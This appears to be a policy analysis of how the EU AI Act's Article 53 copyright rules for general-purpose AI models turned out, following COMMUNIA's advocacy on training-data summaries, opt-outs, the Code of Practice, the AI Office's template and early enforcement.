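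Trade secret law gives a more precise test, with three conditions that CSPLA sets out: the information must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and have been protected by reasonable steps on its owner's part. The address of a public web page is not secret, but the definition also covers information that is secret "as a body", so a collection of public addresses could qualify.

The council concluded that developers could publish the addresses without giving up their trade secrets, because an unfiltered list does not reveal how they selected and processed the material. The council would let them keep those methods secret, along with the names of companies they had licensing contracts with. It added that EU trade-secret law allows rules that require disclosure in the public interest. The council's position is more careful than Parliament's 2026 resolution, in which members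 simply declared that information about the content used is not a trade secret. It is also awkward for the French government, whose culture ministry commissioned the report. In 2025 the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, acknowledged that publishing training data may conflict with business secrecy, but that creators need it to prove infringement.

COMMUNIA's second point was that researchers and policymakers, as well as copyright holders, need to know what went into a model, because they need to understand its behaviour. If only copyright holders could ask, COMMUNIA argued, they would do little with the answers except use them as leverage in negotiations. Buick likewise notes that outsiders may find biases in training data that a developer's staff would miss. This is a strong argument against the French proposal, which offered nothing to researchers with no copyright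 claim.

COMMUNIA's third point was that anyone who posts something online may own copyright in it, so no office could mediate between all of these people and the developers. The French council similarly doubted that the AI Office could handle complaints from 27 countries without far more resources.

That is true of an office that handles requests by hand, but software could answer most of them. The illustrator could upload her picture to a service that checks it against developers' confidential records and reports any match. The data trust that COMMUNIA itself suggested in mid-2023 could have worked in much the same way. COMMUNIA can consistently support such a service alongside public summaries while opposing its use to replace them, as France wanted to do. The council also combined the two, with a public list first and confidential details later if a rightsholder complained. Notifying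 rightsholders unprompted, as Parliament wants the EUIPO to do, would be much harder, because the office would first have to find out who they are.

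## What Article 53 requires and how it compares with COMMUNIA's requests

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its copyright rules for general-purpose AI models are two short paragraphs of Article 53, which have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Act requires neither a work-by-work list nor the third party that France had wanted to put between rightsholders and developers.

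The European Commission's *Article 53* page has the official text. Article 53(1)(c) requires every provider to have a policy for obeying EU copyright law. The policy must cover how the provider finds and respects opt-outs, including by state-of-the-art technical means. Article 53(1)(d) requires the provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", following the AI Office's template. A package of amendments in 2026 changed neither duty.

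The Act's recitals are not binding, but they guide how its articles are interpreted. Recital 105 connects the policy to the opt-out. Once a rightsholder has properly opted out, a provider needs permission to mine the work. Under recital 107, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and take account of trade secrets. A provider could, for example, list its main datasets and describe its other sources in prose. Under recital 108, the AI Office checks whether providers have met these duties but does not review the training data work by work.

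Under Recital 107, the summary is also meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, but the limit on detail makes it poorly suited to this. A photographer has rights in particular pictures, and a summary that is broad but not technical will rarely reveal whether a developer used one of them.

### Models trained outside the EU

Copyright law is territorial. If a company copies pictures in California to train a model there, American law governs the copying. Recital 106 nevertheless applies the duty to have a copyright policy to every provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the copying took place. The stated reason is that a company could otherwise gain a competitive advantage by training under weaker rules abroad.

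In December 2023, when it had only a leaked version of the deal, COMMUNIA said it understood why lawmakers wanted all models on the EU market to meet the same requirements. But copying happens before a model reaches the market, and COMMUNIA could not see how EU copyright law would apply to copying outside the EU without an international agreement.

The best reply to COMMUNIA's doubt is that the Act regulates the sale of a product, much as the EU can refuse a toy made abroad with a banned chemical. On that view, a provider that ignored opt-outs while training in California could breach the AI Act without infringing copyright in the EU. The AI Office could then fine the provider, but a photographer whose opt-out it ignored would have no obvious claim for damages. COMMUNIA's doubt is still reasonable, because only a recital mentions foreign training, and the duty itself refers to "Union law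 on copyright", which does not normally apply outside the EU.

### What COMMUNIA got

| COMMUNIA's request | The final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cover all training content, protected or not | The summary covers "the content used for training" | Met |
| No work-by-work list | Recital 107 asks for broad scope rather than technical detail | Met |
| An independent, accountable body settles the level of detail | The AI Office writes the template, but it is part of the Commission | Mostly met |
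| Replace the "sufficiently detailed summary" with a detailed account of copyright compliance | The phrase stayed, alongside a separate duty to have a copyright policy | Not met |
| Tell the public which opt-outs developers obey | Providers need a policy but do not have to publish it | Not met in the Act |
| A data trust for datasets that are not public | No such body | Not met |
| Lighter duties for small, non-commercial and open-source developers | Some relief, but open-source providers still owe both copyright duties | Partly met |

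Article 53(2) exempts open-source models from two duties on technical documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risks". It does not exempt them from the copyright policy or the summary. Recital 109 calls for simpler compliance for small companies and excuses people who develop models for non-professional or scientific research purposes. Treating research more leniently than open-source models seems sensible, because a university experiment that never reaches the market matters much less to rightsholders than an open model that anyone can use.

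In December 2023, COMMUNIA said that lawmakers had struck "a good balance between what is technically feasible and what is legally necessary". It was pleased with the duty to have a copyright policy and with the wider scope of the training data summary. Its approval depended heavily on a template that did not yet exist, which it hoped would make the words "sufficiently detailed" less vague. It had criticised that wording for months. It still wanted a data trust to give conditional access to datasets that the public could not see.

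### Did lawmakers listen to COMMUNIA?

COMMUNIA wrote that the negotiators had "listened to our calls" to cover all training data. This is possible, since COMMUNIA made the request in April 2023 and the Spanish presidency proposed the change in October. But in May, Quintais publicly described how hard it is to separate protected from unprotected works, and a negotiator considering that problem could easily have reached the same solution.

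The dates give less support to COMMUNIA's account of the copyright policy duty. In December, COMMUNIA presented this duty as an answer to its November proposal. But the presidency had already included the duty in its paper of 17 October, three weeks before that proposal, and COMMUNIA had welcomed the idea in its joint statement. COMMUNIA may have helped to keep the duty in the text, but it did not introduce it in November. The documents show that COMMUNIA and the negotiators agreed on several points, but not that one persuaded the other.

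### The Code of Practice

The Act left the detail to two documents. The Code of Practice would explain how to comply with the policy duty, and the template would specify what the summary must contain. COMMUNIA took part in the work on both.

COMMUNIA's response to the first draft of the Code, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), objected to giving robots.txt a special status. Besides the old problem that only a website's owner controls the file, robots.txt can't handle media embedded from elsewhere, and publishers have to exclude crawlers one by one, often without knowing which ones exist or what they are for. COMMUNIA wanted developers to treat all suitable machine-readable opt-outs the same way.

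For three rounds, the experts drafting the Code resisted requiring compliance with protocols other than robots.txt. They argued that robots.txt was the only international standard available, so they could ask only for "best efforts" on the others. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the final version of 10 July 2025 commits signatories to comply with other appropriate protocols too. COMMUNIA saw this as a response to its own calls, though it acknowledged that rightsholders had asked for the same thing.

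The commitment covers only protocols that a standards body has adopted, or that are technically workable, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in discussions at EU level. The Commission's consultation on such protocols closed only in January 2026, according to CMS's *AI Training vs Copyright* (2026), and the discussions were still under way when the Commission replied to Parliament's resolution of 10 March. Robots.txt therefore kept much of its special status in practice for most of the Code's first year.

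Successive drafts of the Code moved away from the transparency COMMUNIA wanted. The first two would have committed companies to publish a summary of their copyright policy and information about how they complied with opt-outs. The third draft, of 11 March 2025, only encouraged them to publish the summary. It replaced the commitment to publish opt-out information with "reasonable measures" to let affected rightsholders obtain it. COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) complained that the drafters had weakened transparency and blamed the companies' resistance. The companies had a strong position because the Code was voluntary and they could refuse to sign it.

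Rightsholders disliked the draft at least as much. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), major copyright holders said it "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" to those trying to enforce their rights. The final Code still contained no commitment to public disclosure, which COMMUNIA reasonably called a "missed opportunity". Rightsholders choosing how to opt out need to know in advance which signals a company's crawler reads, and publishing this would reveal very little about the data that makes one model better than another.

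The final Code also dropped a proposed duty to examine datasets obtained from third parties, which every group of stakeholders had criticised. COMMUNIA had pointed out in 2024 that a developer cannot impose copyright duties on someone who offers an open dataset for free, but it wanted the developer to remain responsible for finding the opt-outs. The duty in Article 53(1)(c) is not limited to web crawling, but the Code's opt-out measures cover only crawling, so they do little for an illustrator whose picture reaches the developer in a ready-made dataset.

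### The template

In September 2024, COMMUNIA told the AI Office that, for scraped material, the summary should describe the crawling method and include a weighted list of the top domains, so that readers could see which sites mattered most. It also wanted the summary to give the time of collection, the names of licensors and the date after which a developer no longer had to take account of new opt-outs. COMMUNIA accepted that a finished model need not "unlearn" a work, so a rightsholder needs that date to tell whether an opt-out came in time. It argued that trade secrets should not be a reason to withhold any of this information.

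The AI Office consulted on an outline under which developers would list only the top 10% of domains and their main datasets. COMMUNIA reported that civil society organisations and rightsholders wanted complete lists of both, while developers did not want to name any domains. The 10% threshold survived. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), published on 24 July 2025, requires different amounts of detail for different sources:

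- **Public datasets:** the provider names and links to each "large" one, meaning a dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data used for any one type of content, such as text or images. A general description is enough for the rest.
- **Licensed data:** the provider states whether it has commercial licences and for what types of content, but does not have to name the licensors.
- **Other private datasets:** the provider names the main ones only if their use is publicly known.
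- **Scraped data:** the provider names its crawlers, describes their purpose and behaviour, gives the months of collection and lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.
- **Opt-outs:** the provider describes what it did to respect them, including the protocols it obeyed.

Providers must also describe their use of customers' data and of material generated by other AI models. The template does not cover pages that a chatbot fetches to answer a question, unless the model learns from them.

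The template is closer to COMMUNIA's November 2023 proposal than Article 53 itself is, because it covers both sources and protocols. It leaves out the weights, the licensors and the cut-off date for opt-outs, all of which COMMUNIA had requested, although the months of collection give a rough idea of the cut-off date. The Commission declined to require details of individual works, saying this would go beyond a "summary".

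A large company that scrapes a million domains has to list 100,000 of them, while a small company that scrapes the same million has to list only 1,000. The listed domains are those with the most content, so a national newspaper will probably appear in either list, while an illustrator's own site with forty pictures will probably appear in neither. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular unlisted domain. This is voluntary, but it would help the illustrator a great deal if it were compulsory.

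The domain list has another gap because it covers only what a provider, or someone working for it, has scraped. A provider that takes the same pages from Common Crawl reports a public dataset and lists no domains. In 2023, COMMUNIA thought naming a public dataset would be enough. It often is, because anyone can then search the dataset, but Common Crawl has many editions, so a rightsholder has to know which one to search.

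COMMUNIA was one of more than 430 respondents to the first consultation, but the think tank Open Future has a more specific claim to have influenced the template. According to Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the template's categories of data sources follow its own proposal, and the accompanying notice reflects its account of who has a legitimate interest in the data. Open Future still thought that the Commission had watered down much of the detail, for example by accepting very broad ranges for the size of the training data.

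### Can rightsholders use the summaries?

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. In March, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none. Some companies had put a paragraph or two about training data in their other documentation. The AI Office could not yet punish anyone because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026.

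The approach of that date seems to have prompted providers to publish summaries. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, keeps a public record of them. It had found 39 by 7 August and 80 by late 2026, but it also lists 46 models that it thinks should have a summary and apparently don't. The figure of 46 is preliminary, because a variant of an existing model does not always need its own summary and outsiders often can't tell how closely two models are related.

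The summaries were of poor quality. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had said which websites it crawled, although the template asks for domains. Most providers named Common Crawl but not the edition they had used. Mistral did not identify its crawlers, so website owners could not block them by name. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI had put its own on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

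Because of these omissions, publishers can't make the check that COMMUNIA had in mind in 2023, which was to compare a developer's list of sources with the protocols it claims to obey. The largest developers had barely tried COMMUNIA's model of disclosure, so one can't yet conclude that the model fails, but it does need someone to enforce it.

The AI Accountability Lab also grades each summary, using 242 questions about whether the information is clear and complete and whether people can find, understand and act on it. On its *GPAI Training Transparency* page, every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta has a D+ for usefulness. Mistral, whose business secrets the French government had wanted to protect, gets a C throughout. The best grades go to much smaller developers with open models, such as Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France.

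The grades reflect the lab's own reading of the rules, and a well-written summary could still be inaccurate. Even so, the pattern counts against the argument COMMUNIA and its allies made in October 2023 that disclosure would overburden small developers. Developers who build openly from the start probably have better records and less to hide, so filling in a form of a few pages does not seem a great burden for them.

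### Enforcement and the next review

The AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models and order changes. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that week that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission chose companies that had not published the template or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one and then a fine.

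Rightsholders have a limited role in enforcement. Any person or company can use the AI Office's new complaint tool, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). A publisher could complain that a summary has no list of domains. However, because of the limit in recital 108, the AI Office will not tell a photographer whether a developer used a particular picture. To find out, she would still have to go to court or rely on the developer's goodwill.

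Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These models include GPT-4 and the early versions of Stable Diffusion, the models over which the dispute began. If these providers cannot find the information despite their best efforts, or finding it would take disproportionate effort, they may leave gaps as long as they explain them. A company that never kept proper records could therefore disclose less than one that did.

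Earlier in 2026, the European Commission had replied to Parliament's call for an itemised list in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*. It defended the template as a way to give rightsholders insight into training data, and described the top 10% of domains as part of what summaries should contain. It promised to explore "complementary mechanisms" to help rightsholders get the information they need to license their works and enforce their rights, but did not promise a work-by-work list.

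It was also finishing a study of a central register of opt-outs that would use digital fingerprints to recognise works. COMMUNIA had asked for a public register in its 2024 submission. Fingerprints would keep an opt-out linked to a picture copied from the illustrator's site to the magazine's, which robots.txt cannot do. A register would not by itself reveal whether a developer had used the picture, but a developer that had to check its data against the register would find it difficult to claim it did not know about the opt-out.

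Larger changes would have to come through the Copyright Directive, which the Commission is reviewing. It asked for evidence in the first half of 2026, including on licensing and enforcement for generative AI. COMMUNIA's *Submission to the Call for Evidence* (2026), sent in June, asked lawmakers to state explicitly that Articles 3 and 4 cover the training and development of AI. COMMUNIA was especially worried about publicly funded research groups. Many qualify for Article 3, under which rightsholders cannot opt out, but their funders expect them to release open models that companies may then use commercially. Some groups are unsure whether such releases disqualify them from Article 3, so they rely on Article 4 instead or avoid text and data mining altogether. COMMUNIA wants the law to confirm that releasing a model or dataset openly does not in itself take the research outside Article 3.

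That would help open research, but it would also make the boundary between the two exceptions more important, because a company could build a commercial product on an open model that a university had lawfully trained on opted-out works. As an alternative to licensing, COMMUNIA's *Our response to the Commission's call for evidence* (2026) proposes that commercial AI systems trained on publicly available information should contribute to the upkeep of the archives, libraries and projects such as Wikipedia on which they depend. That summary of its priorities does not mention training-data disclosure, on which COMMUNIA campaigned in 2023.
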